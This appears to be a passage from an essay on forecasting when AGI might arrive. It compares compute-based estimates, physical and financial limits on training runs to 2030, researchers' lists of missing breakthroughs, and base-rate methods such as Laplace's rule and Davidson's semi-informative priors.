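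The starting point is also uncertain, since companies rarely publish their training compute. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) used the same figure in September 2025 when it asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ by June 2027. Someone may already have done so. *My picture of the present in AI*, an unofficial estimate, puts Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Spud at about 10²⁷. This is based on a calculation that 200,000 H100 chips (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023) running for three months at 40% of peak speed would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

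Grok 4 is a convenient reference because its compute is better documented, but it was not the best model of its time. Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and that some people suspect it lacked their algorithmic improvements. GPT-5 did well with less training compute than its predecessor. Assuming Grok 4 had the best algorithms of mid-2025 therefore probably overstates its effective compute and makes AGI look closer.

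### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published the most influential estimate of how much computation it might take to produce transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No such system existed to measure, so she used biology as a guide.

Her lowest anchor is a human lifetime. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person who has lived a billion seconds, about 32 years, has used 10²⁴ operations. Her highest anchor is evolution. All animal nervous systems together performed very roughly 10⁴¹ operations before humans appeared. For the anchors in between, she based the size of an artificial network on the brain's computing power or the amount of information in the genome, then used scaling laws to estimate how much training the network would need.

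The computation needed to train a brain-sized network depends heavily on how long the network must act before its performance can be scored. A next-word prediction can be scored immediately, whereas managing a project may take weeks of work to produce a single piece of feedback. Cotra gave weight to short, medium and long delays. Her combined estimate centered on roughly 10³⁵ operations with 2020 algorithms, and her median date was 2050. In 2022 she moved the date to about 2040, partly because automating AI research might be enough and partly because training with short delays looked more promising than before.

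Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that the computation a brain uses is no guide to what a machine that works differently will need. As an example he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used a comparison with the brain to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky replied that the anchors are more useful for setting bounds than for predicting a year. This is fair for the upper bound, since evolution produced human intelligence without an engineer. The lower bound has already failed as a forecast, since GPT-4 used about 20 times the lifetime amount and Grok 4 about 500 times.

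Cotra's largest error was probably her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed it would halve the computing requirement every two to three years, which would cut the requirement by a factor of about 4 in five years. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.5 a year, or about 500 in five years, a difference equivalent to a whole development generation.

Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Multiplying by 500 to account for better algorithms since 2020 makes that equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms. By this measure, Cotra's central requirement was 2.8 generations away and the evolution anchor was 5.8 away. Replacing 3.5 with the ends of Whitfill and colleagues' interval puts the central requirement between 0.2 and 3.4 generations away.

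### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a method that estimates the compute needed without comparing models to the brain. If a judge can't tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model can presumably do the part of a scientist's work that goes into writing papers. The method uses scaling laws to calculate how much training compute a model would need to imitate scientists' papers that well.

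The calculation relies on a convenient property of the loss. The loss above the floor equals the evidence, on average, that each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. To become 90% sure, starting from even odds, the judge needs a total of ln 9, or 2.2. With GPT-4's 0.14 per token, about 16 tokens are enough. Human judges are much less perceptive, so the method includes a factor s for how many times more text they need:

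loss allowed above the floor = 2.2 × s / length of the text

If a paper is 10,000 tokens long and a human judge needs, for illustration, 20 times as much text as an ideal one, the allowed loss is 0.0044 and the Chinchilla formula gives a requirement of about 10³⁵ operations. This happens to match Cotra's central figure, but the agreement means little, because the requirement falls to 3 × 10³⁰ if the judge needs 100 times as much text and rises to 4 × 10⁴³ if the judge is ideal.

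The scaling law is another weak point, because the calculation extends it about ten orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla formula to data reconstructed from Hoffmann's charts. Their version lowers the requirement for the same paper and judge from 10³⁵ to about 3 × 10³². That is 2.0 generations beyond Grok 4 instead of 3.3, after allowing for algorithmic progress since Chinchilla.

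A more basic objection is that a model could learn to imitate text without being able to do the work behind it. For example, it could write a convincing report of laboratory experiments that it couldn't run. Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound because a system can do useful work long before its writing becomes indistinguishable from a person's. Later events support them, since OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their perplexity hardly changed. But the bound holds only for abilities that the text fully reveals, which don't include running a laboratory.

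### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner extrapolated from past models instead of calculating a requirement from first principles. He argued in 2024 that GPT-2 had the abilities of a preschooler and GPT-4 those of a smart high-school student, and that another jump of the same size could produce a system able to do an AI researcher's job. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years and 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5.

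His best guess of five orders of magnitude over four years is higher than his own trends imply. If compute and algorithms each add half an order of magnitude a year, the total is four. To reach five, raw compute has to grow a thousandfold, which he thought would take a cluster costing $100 billion or more. He considered hundredfold growth very likely but thousandfold growth only plausible.

Aschenbrenner added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which he did not count in orders of magnitude. It means removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it reason step by step, use tools or work inside software that plans and checks its attempts. METR found that post-training, tools and better agent software together raised GPT-4's score on a set of agent tasks from 5% for the base model to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner also thought models could gain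 a lot from more thinking time. Models in 2024 could use a few hundred tokens of reasoning coherently, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, whereas millions of tokens would correspond to months of work.

Much of this has since happened. Developers now train models to reason at length and to operate computers, two of the improvements on his list. A third, long-term memory, was still missing from GPT-5. Effective compute has also grown at close to the rate he expected. If the leading models of spring 2026 used 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, raw compute had grown by 1.8 orders of magnitude since GPT-4, and three years of algorithmic progress add another 1.6. The total is 3.4 of the 5 orders of magnitude he expected, with about 65% of the period elapsed.

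The comparison with schoolchildren is the weakest part of the argument. Even if the next jump in compute is as large as the last, it may not produce a model at a researcher's level, and no child resembles a model that solves research mathematics but forgets yesterday's conversation. Aschenbrenner would answer that forecasters should be unsure about how many orders of magnitude are needed rather than about the year. Since the world is passing through so many of them this decade, much of the probability should fall in these years. This reasoning is sound for someone who thinks any requirement within about ten orders of magnitude is roughly equally likely, but it won't persuade someone who expects that no amount of scaling is enough.

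The table puts the three methods on one scale, using an algorithmic gain of 3.5 times a year from each method's reference date to Grok 4's release in July 2025.

| Requirement | Operations required | Algorithms of | Grok 4 in the same terms | Generations from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ | 2020 | 3 × 10²⁹ | Already passed |
| Aschenbrenner, best guess | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2023 | 9 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 |
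| Direct Approach, refitted formula | 3 × 10³² | 2022 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2.0 |
| Cotra, central estimate | 10³⁵ | 2020 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 2.8 |
| Direct Approach, original formula | 10³⁵ | 2022 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3.3 |
| Cotra, evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 2020 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 5.8 |

Models released since Grok 4 have probably used up about 0.4 of these generations, if the unofficial estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ is right.

Time horizons give a partial check. If tenfold compute lengthens the horizon 2.8 times, then lengthening it 50 times, from a working week to a working year, takes 3.7 orders of magnitude more effective compute, or 1.9 generations from the models of late 2026. That is in the middle of the table, although the 2.8 figure comes from much smaller and less capable models. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test compute-based forecasts as critically as they test climate models, because these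 forecasts already influence investment. For now, the spread between the methods' results is the best indication of how uncertain each method is.

### How large a run is feasible by 2030

The evidence is firmer for how much computing power can be built than for how much is needed, because building it depends on factories and power stations. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, from 2024, examined four constraints and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's, a difference of 2.6 orders of magnitude, or 1.3 generations of raw compute.

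| Constraint | What could be available by 2030 | Largest run | Generations above Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 1.0 to 2.8 |
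| Latency | Depends on the network and the training method | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 1.9 to 2.7 |

Latency is the time signals take to pass through the chips and the network. A larger model has more steps that must happen one after another, so extra chips eventually stop making the run faster.

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. Its power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, from 5,000 times Llama's to about 200 times, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

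Algorithmic progress nearly doubles the number of generations. At 3.5 times a year, it adds about 2.5 orders of magnitude over the four and a half years from Grok 4 to the start of 2030, on top of 2.6 from raw compute. The total is 5.1 orders of magnitude, or 2.5 generations of effective compute, with a range of 2.0 to 4.8 generations across Whitfill and colleagues' interval for the rate of algorithmic progress. With 2.5 generations, developers could reach Aschenbrenner's requirement and the refitted Direct Approach before 2030, but would fall just short of Cotra's central estimate and well short of the original Direct Approach. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore affects the answer more than whether the largest run of 2030 uses 10²⁹ or 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

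### Where the limits stand at the end of 2026

Power has grown quickly enough so far. The New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic draws about 1.1 gigawatts, and the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the largest site would reach 6 gigawatts in 2028.

The record for computing power at one site has grown faster still, doubling every seven months. In its June 2026 list of sites, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Between those two dates, the record would double about every ten months. The list can't include unannounced sites, so this slowdown may disappear as companies announce new ones.

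A site of Hyperion's size could supply about one more generation of raw compute. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. Hyperion should be about ten times as powerful, so in nine months it could do the work of some 2,000 GPT-4 runs, or 4 × 10²⁸ operations, which is 80 times as many as were used to train Grok 4. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about five such sites working together, or fewer with more efficient arithmetic.

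Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which collects its findings up to November 2026, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while that of the largest training runs grows fivefold. Runs can outgrow the supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it. They still have room to do so, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and a final training run uses only part of a company's compute. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* found that AI power was split roughly equally among training, experiments and serving users. But if a run uses a tenth of the available chips and that share doubles every year, runs will need all of them in a little over three years.

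Money looks like a tighter limit than it did in 2024. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. At that price, the five Hyperion-sized sites would cost over $900 billion. Chips will become cheaper, and the owner could use the sites for other work afterward, but few companies could raise even half as much. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. From then on, the buildout depends on borrowing, outside investors or much higher revenue.

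Revenue is growing very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier, and finds that Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still considers growth to 2030 feasible, but names a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons it might fail.

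Data is the hardest limit to assess. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens for each adjustable number in the model, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would take about 800 trillion tokens, or about 600 trillion words. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow 50% by 2030. That would be just enough if all of it were worth learning from, but much of it isn't. Aschenbrenner points out that removing duplicates cuts Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, from over 100 trillion tokens to about 30 trillion.

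Developers can train a model on the same text several times, but after about 16 repetitions it learns almost nothing more. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that even new text often repeats what the model has already learned, since ten thousand descriptions of churches may teach it little more than how to describe a church. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that the largest model of 2028 will have less than a quarter of the data it should, which may reduce a nominal 30-fold gain in effective compute over 2026 to about 20-fold. Images, video and model-written text could fill part of the gap, but companies don't publish how well they work.

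### Arguments for a slowdown

Several sources of growth can only be used once. Since 2020, developers have made training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI credits longer runs with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because better chips and algorithms arrive before they finish. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stop getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, and a hundredfold increase would take 3.6 years instead of 2.9.

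Larger projects also take longer to finish. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between the decision to build and the first results. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about six months, building a large data center takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors who want to see a return from each stage before paying for the next must wait longer each time. On the old trend, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

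The delay could easily be shorter. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and Edelman and Ho accept that lead times may grow by only a few months per tenfold step. Investors could also commit money before they see returns, as many seem to have done in 2026. But chip factories take longer to build than that data center did, so the argument is strongest for the second generation from now, which would need new factories.

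In a 2025 essay, Toby Ord estimated that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute takes about a million times more compute for reinforcement learning, or about a thousand times more per answer to let the model reason for longer. Increases that large were practical for reinforcement learning while it used a tiny part of training compute. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and the one after that by about 9. Longer reasoning requires the extra compute again for every answer.

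Ord's exchange rates rely heavily on a few published charts, and the one for longer reasoning may be too pessimistic. A result for the board game Hex, cited by Aschenbrenner, implies a factor of about 250 instead of a thousand. Serving models is also becoming more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the computing power behind it grew only 2.6 times. At that rate, capacity would grow a thousandfold in four and a half years. Pretraining has also recently started improving again, as the steep fall in the perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-5.3 shows. Ord gives a good reason not to expect another jump that takes as little computing power as the one from reasoning, but his argument doesn't limit progress from better base models.

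Whitfill and colleagues modeled how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. Their model assumes that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also need compute. A compute shortage therefore slows progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Given that compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the two rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon. When the model also includes human researchers, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

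They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. An AI system with a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected a milder effect, with extra investment in algorithms making up for part of the slowdown in compute growth.

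Events since then have weakened the case for 2033. If the best models can already do tasks of about a week, and their horizon doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach month-long tasks in mid-2027, before the slowdown begins. The strict proportionality also looks doubtful. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, only slightly faster than the earlier growth in Whitfill and colleagues' data. Yet the horizon began to double almost twice as fast, so something other than compute must have contributed, most likely the new methods for training models to reason. The model also assumes that AI can't speed up algorithmic research without more hardware, but Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats this as a serious possibility.

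The warning about harder milestones still holds despite these objections. If the milestone is a year of reliable work rather than a month of work with a 50% chance of success, reaching it takes several more doublings, most of which could come after 2028. Aschenbrenner, the most optimistic of these forecasters, expects growth in compute as a whole to slow in a similar way, because spending can't rise much beyond a trillion-dollar cluster and chipmakers can specialize their designs for AI only once. He expects "a slow slog" after the early 2030s. If raw compute then grew only at the historical rate of Moore's law, which he puts at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, another hundredfold increase would take 13 to 20 years.

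## Counting missing breakthroughs, and using base rates

Trends in compute, index scores and task length are a poor guide if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, because they could all continue for years without producing AGI. A forecaster who thinks ideas are missing can list them and estimate how long such discoveries take. One who distrusts such lists can ignore how AI works and base the estimate only on how long people have been trying to build AGI.

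### What researchers think is missing

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has given one of the most specific lists of missing breakthroughs. He expects AGI to need one or two more big ones, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026). His candidates in January were continual learning, better memory and more efficient use of the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Continual learning means learning from experience after release, as an employee learns on the job. Models don't do this now because developers freeze them after training.

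In February Hassabis added consistency and long-term planning, as Sharma reports in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. He pointed out that models can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in elementary mathematics if someone words the question a certain way. In April, in Y Combinator's *How to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he said that continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory were unsolved and that AGI would probably require all of them. He later still brought his forecast for AGI forward to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. A forecaster can therefore list several unsolved problems and still expect AGI within a few years.

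Sam Altman said AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but probably not a big one, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He also told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI or was very close, but withdrew the claim a few days later.

Yann LeCun thinks large language models are a dead end, but Hassabis disagrees. In a 2022 paper, LeCun proposed building machines around a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions so that the machine can plan. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world to teach a machine such a model. François Chollet argues that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and that large models make up for low efficiency with enormous amounts of training. He wants systems that can compose a new program for each new problem.

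Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, has shifted his emphasis from reliability to generalization. In 2023 he said that if language models turned out to have little economic value, poor reliability would be the most likely reason. In late 2025 he said that models generalize far worse than people do, and that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. His opinion carries extra weight because he helped start the age of scaling.

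Many academics share these doubts. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The society also had 24 researchers assess the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the gaps they identified: long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world.

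The 76% is weaker evidence against early AGI than it looks. AAAI (2025) reports that 67% of the 475 respondents worked mainly in academia. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% answered those on reasoning, for example, and 31% those on AI with a physical body. The survey also predates GPT-5. Most importantly, someone who expects one more breakthrough next year could give the same answer as someone who expects ten over a century. Hassabis, for example, could have answered "unlikely" and still forecast AGI for 2028.

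Of the respondents who answered the question about reasoning, 62% thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Language models have since produced new results on open mathematical problems, apparently without such a design, although they can run programs as tools. This makes the 50% figure look too high, though the majority could still be right about some kinds of reasoning.

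### Why the lists get shorter

The main reply to these lists is that earlier ones shrank faster than their writers expected. In January 2022, LeCun argued that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explained this. GPT-4, released 14 months later, could answer such questions.

Models took longer to do well on Chollet's first ARC test, a set of visual puzzles from 2019. GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, solved 76% within the test's cost limit and 88% with far more computing power.

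Whether this happened "without a new paradigm" depends on what counts as one. Models like o3 are still large neural networks that predict text, which supports the view that the current approach is enough. But developers had to find a new way of training them, and Chollet thought that o3 in effect searched for a program to solve each puzzle, much as he had recommended. The ARC result shows that the missing ability arrived sooner than the test's history suggested, but not that scale alone would have produced it.

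Some items also became narrower. In January 2025, Hassabis named reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a goal into smaller goals) and long-term memory. By April 2026, "reasoning" had become "long-term reasoning", and memory was still on the list. This narrowing fits what happened, since models learned to reason for minutes and then hours but did not learn to manage a project for a year. A critic could also call it moving the goalposts.

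The remaining items are mostly about acting over a long time and dealing with the unfamiliar.

| Missing ability | Named by | Evidence in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Hassabis, AAAI panel | GPT-6 Astra loses what it learns when a session ends |
| Long-term memory | Hassabis, AAAI panel | On the AGI score, GPT-5 got zero for storing new memories |
| Long-term planning and reasoning | Hassabis, LeCun, AAAI panel | The best models complete software tasks of about a week, but only half the time |
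| Consistency | Hassabis, Sutskever | On OpenAI's research tasks, the horizon at 80% success rose only from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months |
| Efficient learning in new situations | Chollet, Sutskever | Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, while people solve nearly everything |
| Physical understanding | LeCun, AAAI panel | Google DeepMind's robot model installed a light bulb in 36% of attempts |

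Hassabis would add creativity to the list because he thinks finding the right question is much harder than solving a known one. Models have also done badly on METR's tests of research judgment.

The table's six rows could correspond to one missing breakthrough or to ten. A model that could keep learning after release might gain long-term memory by the same means. Consistency might take only thousands of small repairs, with no breakthrough. Physical understanding, on the other hand, might take several discoveries by itself.

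### From a list to a waiting time

Suppose that AGI needs k more breakthroughs and that they arrive independently at a steady average rate of r per generation. The total wait then follows a gamma distribution, the standard distribution for the time until the kth of a series of random events. Its mean is k/r generations. For k = 3, the chance that all three breakthroughs arrive within g generations is

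P = 1 − e^(−rg) × (1 + rg + (rg)²/2)

The part after the minus sign is the chance that only zero, one or two have arrived by then.

The rate has to come from history. Someone might count three major breakthroughs in the six generations from GPT-1 to GPT-6: the transformer, the network design behind all of these models; training on human feedback, which turned GPT-3 into a usable assistant; and training models to reason at length. That makes r = 0.5, or one breakthrough every two generations.

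If k is 3, the number of items Hassabis listed in April, the mean wait is six generations. The chance of AGI is 8% within two generations and 46% within five. Mustafa Suleyman's "two to five generations" refers to chips. If it referred to GPT models, it would be possible but somewhat optimistic by this calculation.

| Breakthroughs needed | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | Chance within 5 generations |
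|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 generations | 1.4 | 4.6 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 71% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 46% |
| 5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 11% |
| 10 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 28.4 | Under 0.1% |

A forecaster who doesn't know whether one breakthrough is missing or five can't say whether AGI within five generations is very likely or unlikely. The rate of breakthroughs is almost as uncertain. Three breakthroughs in six generations are statistically compatible with rates from one every 0.8 generations to one every seven. If three breakthroughs are missing (k = 3), the median wait for AGI therefore ranges from 2 to 20 generations.

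If AGI needs ten medium-sized breakthroughs and an average of two arrive per generation, the median wait is 4.8 generations, close to the 5.3 for three big ones. But the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile narrows from 2.2–10.6 generations to 3.1–7.1, because delays and lucky finds tend to cancel out over many small steps. If Altman is right about the size of the remaining breakthroughs, the date of AGI should be easier to predict than if it depends on one or two big discoveries.

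The formula also assumes that discoveries come in a single stream, at a fixed average rate per generation whatever the field works on. If researchers instead work on all three problems at once, and each takes two generations on average, AGI arrives when the last one is solved, and the median drops from 5.3 generations to 3.2. The longer figure is more realistic if the problems have to be solved in order, for example because nobody can work on long-term planning until models have memory.

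Past breakthroughs may also be a poor guide to future ones. Many more researchers now work on AI, with far more computing power and help from AI systems, which should raise the rate of breakthroughs. But the easiest discoveries tend to come first. The historical count is also biased because people call an idea a breakthrough only after it has worked, which leaves out ideas that looked just as important but led nowhere.

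The Median Group, a small research group, built a timelines model on similar reasoning. The group listed major technical insights in the history of AI, defined as advances that improve a system's abilities without requiring more resources. The user guesses what share of the necessary insights people have already found, and the model calculates how long the rest will take.

At a steady rate the calculation is simple:

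years left = years so far × (share missing / share found)

The field is usually dated to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, 70 years ago. If researchers have found half of the insights needed for AGI, the other half will take another 70 years at the same pace. If they have found 90%, the rest will take about 8 years, and at 95% less than 4. Greg Brockman has claimed to be 70–80% of the way to AGI. If that meant the share of insights found since 1956, 18 to 30 years would remain, far longer than the couple of years he expected.

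This model's weakness is that nobody knows k, the number of insights still missing, or the share already found. Even a long and careful list of past insights doesn't show how many are left. The model is still useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Anyone who expects AGI within four years and a steady rate of discovery must also believe that about 95% of the insights are already known.

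### Counting only failures

Laplace's rule of succession doesn't require a list of missing breakthroughs. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each generation as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success, and assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial.

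The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ for any particular p. Averaged over all values of p, it is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + k failures in a row is likewise 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next k generations all fail, given that n have failed already:

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

With k = 1, this leaves a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next generation succeeds.

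There have been six numbered GPT generations. If none of them was AGI, n = 6 and GPT-7 has a 1/8, or 12.5%, chance of being AGI. The chance of reaching AGI within two generations is 22%, and within five it is 42%. The median is seven more generations, because the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived by then is 7/(7 + 7), or one half. The distribution has a long tail, with a 10% chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after 63 more generations.

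The answer depends on where the counting starts and on what counts as a trial. The last column is based on 13 months per GPT generation and a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index about every seven weeks, to make the table's rows comparable.

| Trial | Counting from | Failures so far | Chance at the next trial | Median further trials | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered GPT model | GPT-1, 2018 | 6 | 12.5% | 7 | 7.6 years |
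| Numbered GPT model | GPT-4, 2023 | 3 | 20% | 4 | 4.3 years |
| New record on the index | February 2024 | 17 | 5.3% | 18 | 2.5 years |
| Calendar year | 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 71 | 71 years |

The median number of further trials is always n + 1, so the rule predicts a wait about as long as the time already counted, provided that trials keep coming at the same pace. Starting the count at Dartmouth gives a wait of a lifetime and starting it in 2024 gives two or three years, but neither calculation provides any information about AI.

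A forecaster who thinks large language models are the way to AGI can reasonably begin with GPT-1, because these models hardly existed before 2018 and earlier failures are weak evidence about them. LeCun would have no reason to leave out the earlier decades, since he expects a different approach to succeed. Starting at GPT-4 is harder to justify, because it leaves out three failures of the same kind of system.

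### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's rule to calendar years since 1956 and found two serious faults. One is that the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. At the time of the Dartmouth workshop, it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Applied to GPT models, it would have given GPT-1 a 50% chance of being AGI, which nobody who understood the model would have believed, and put the chance of AGI by GPT-6 at 86%.

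The rule is also too sensitive to the length of each trial. The 91% chance within ten years becomes 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month. The choice of interval provides no information about AI, so it shouldn't change the forecast.

Davidson addresses this by letting the forecaster choose four inputs: when serious efforts began, what counts as a trial, the chance of success on the first trial, and how quickly failures should lower that chance. He sets the last input with "virtual successes", imaginary results that represent what the forecaster believed before the trials began. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with a first-trial chance of 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

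With one virtual success, Davidson's usual choice, and a first-trial chance of 1/N, the formulas are

chance at the next trial = 1 / (N + n)

chance that the next k trials all fail = (N + n − 1) / (N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case N = 2. A forecaster can avoid both faults by first deciding, say, that 20 years of effort should have had a 10% chance of success, and then calculating N for any convenient trial length. Shorter trials each have a smaller chance of success, so the forecast hardly changes.

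To choose N, Davidson looked at comparable efforts, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. His 11 examples of ambitious scientific and technological projects took a median of 75 years. He settled on a first-trial chance between 1/1000 and 1/100 when each trial is a year of research, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak, and a list of completed projects leaves out those nobody finished, but the resulting chance is still much more reasonable than 50%.

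He also varied the kind of trial. The table gives his 2021 estimates of the probability of AGI by the end of 2036.

| Trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Defining trials by compute raises the probability because compute grows quickly. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, there are about 160 trials a year instead of one. Someone who thinks compute drives progress should therefore expect AGI earlier than someone who thinks research just takes time, even if both start from the same historical examples. If compute grows more slowly, there are fewer trials each year.

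Davidson's combined estimate gave 30% of the initial weight to each kind of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he considered plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

The same method can improve the estimate for GPT generations. There is no good historical data on the chance that the first model in a series becomes AGI, so the table shows several values.

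| Chance given to GPT-1 | Chance for GPT-7 | Chance within 5 generations | Median further generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12.5% | 42% | 7 |
| 1/10 | 6.3% | 25% | 15 |
| 1/20 | 3.8% | 17% | 25 |
| 1/50 | 1.8% | 8% | 55 |

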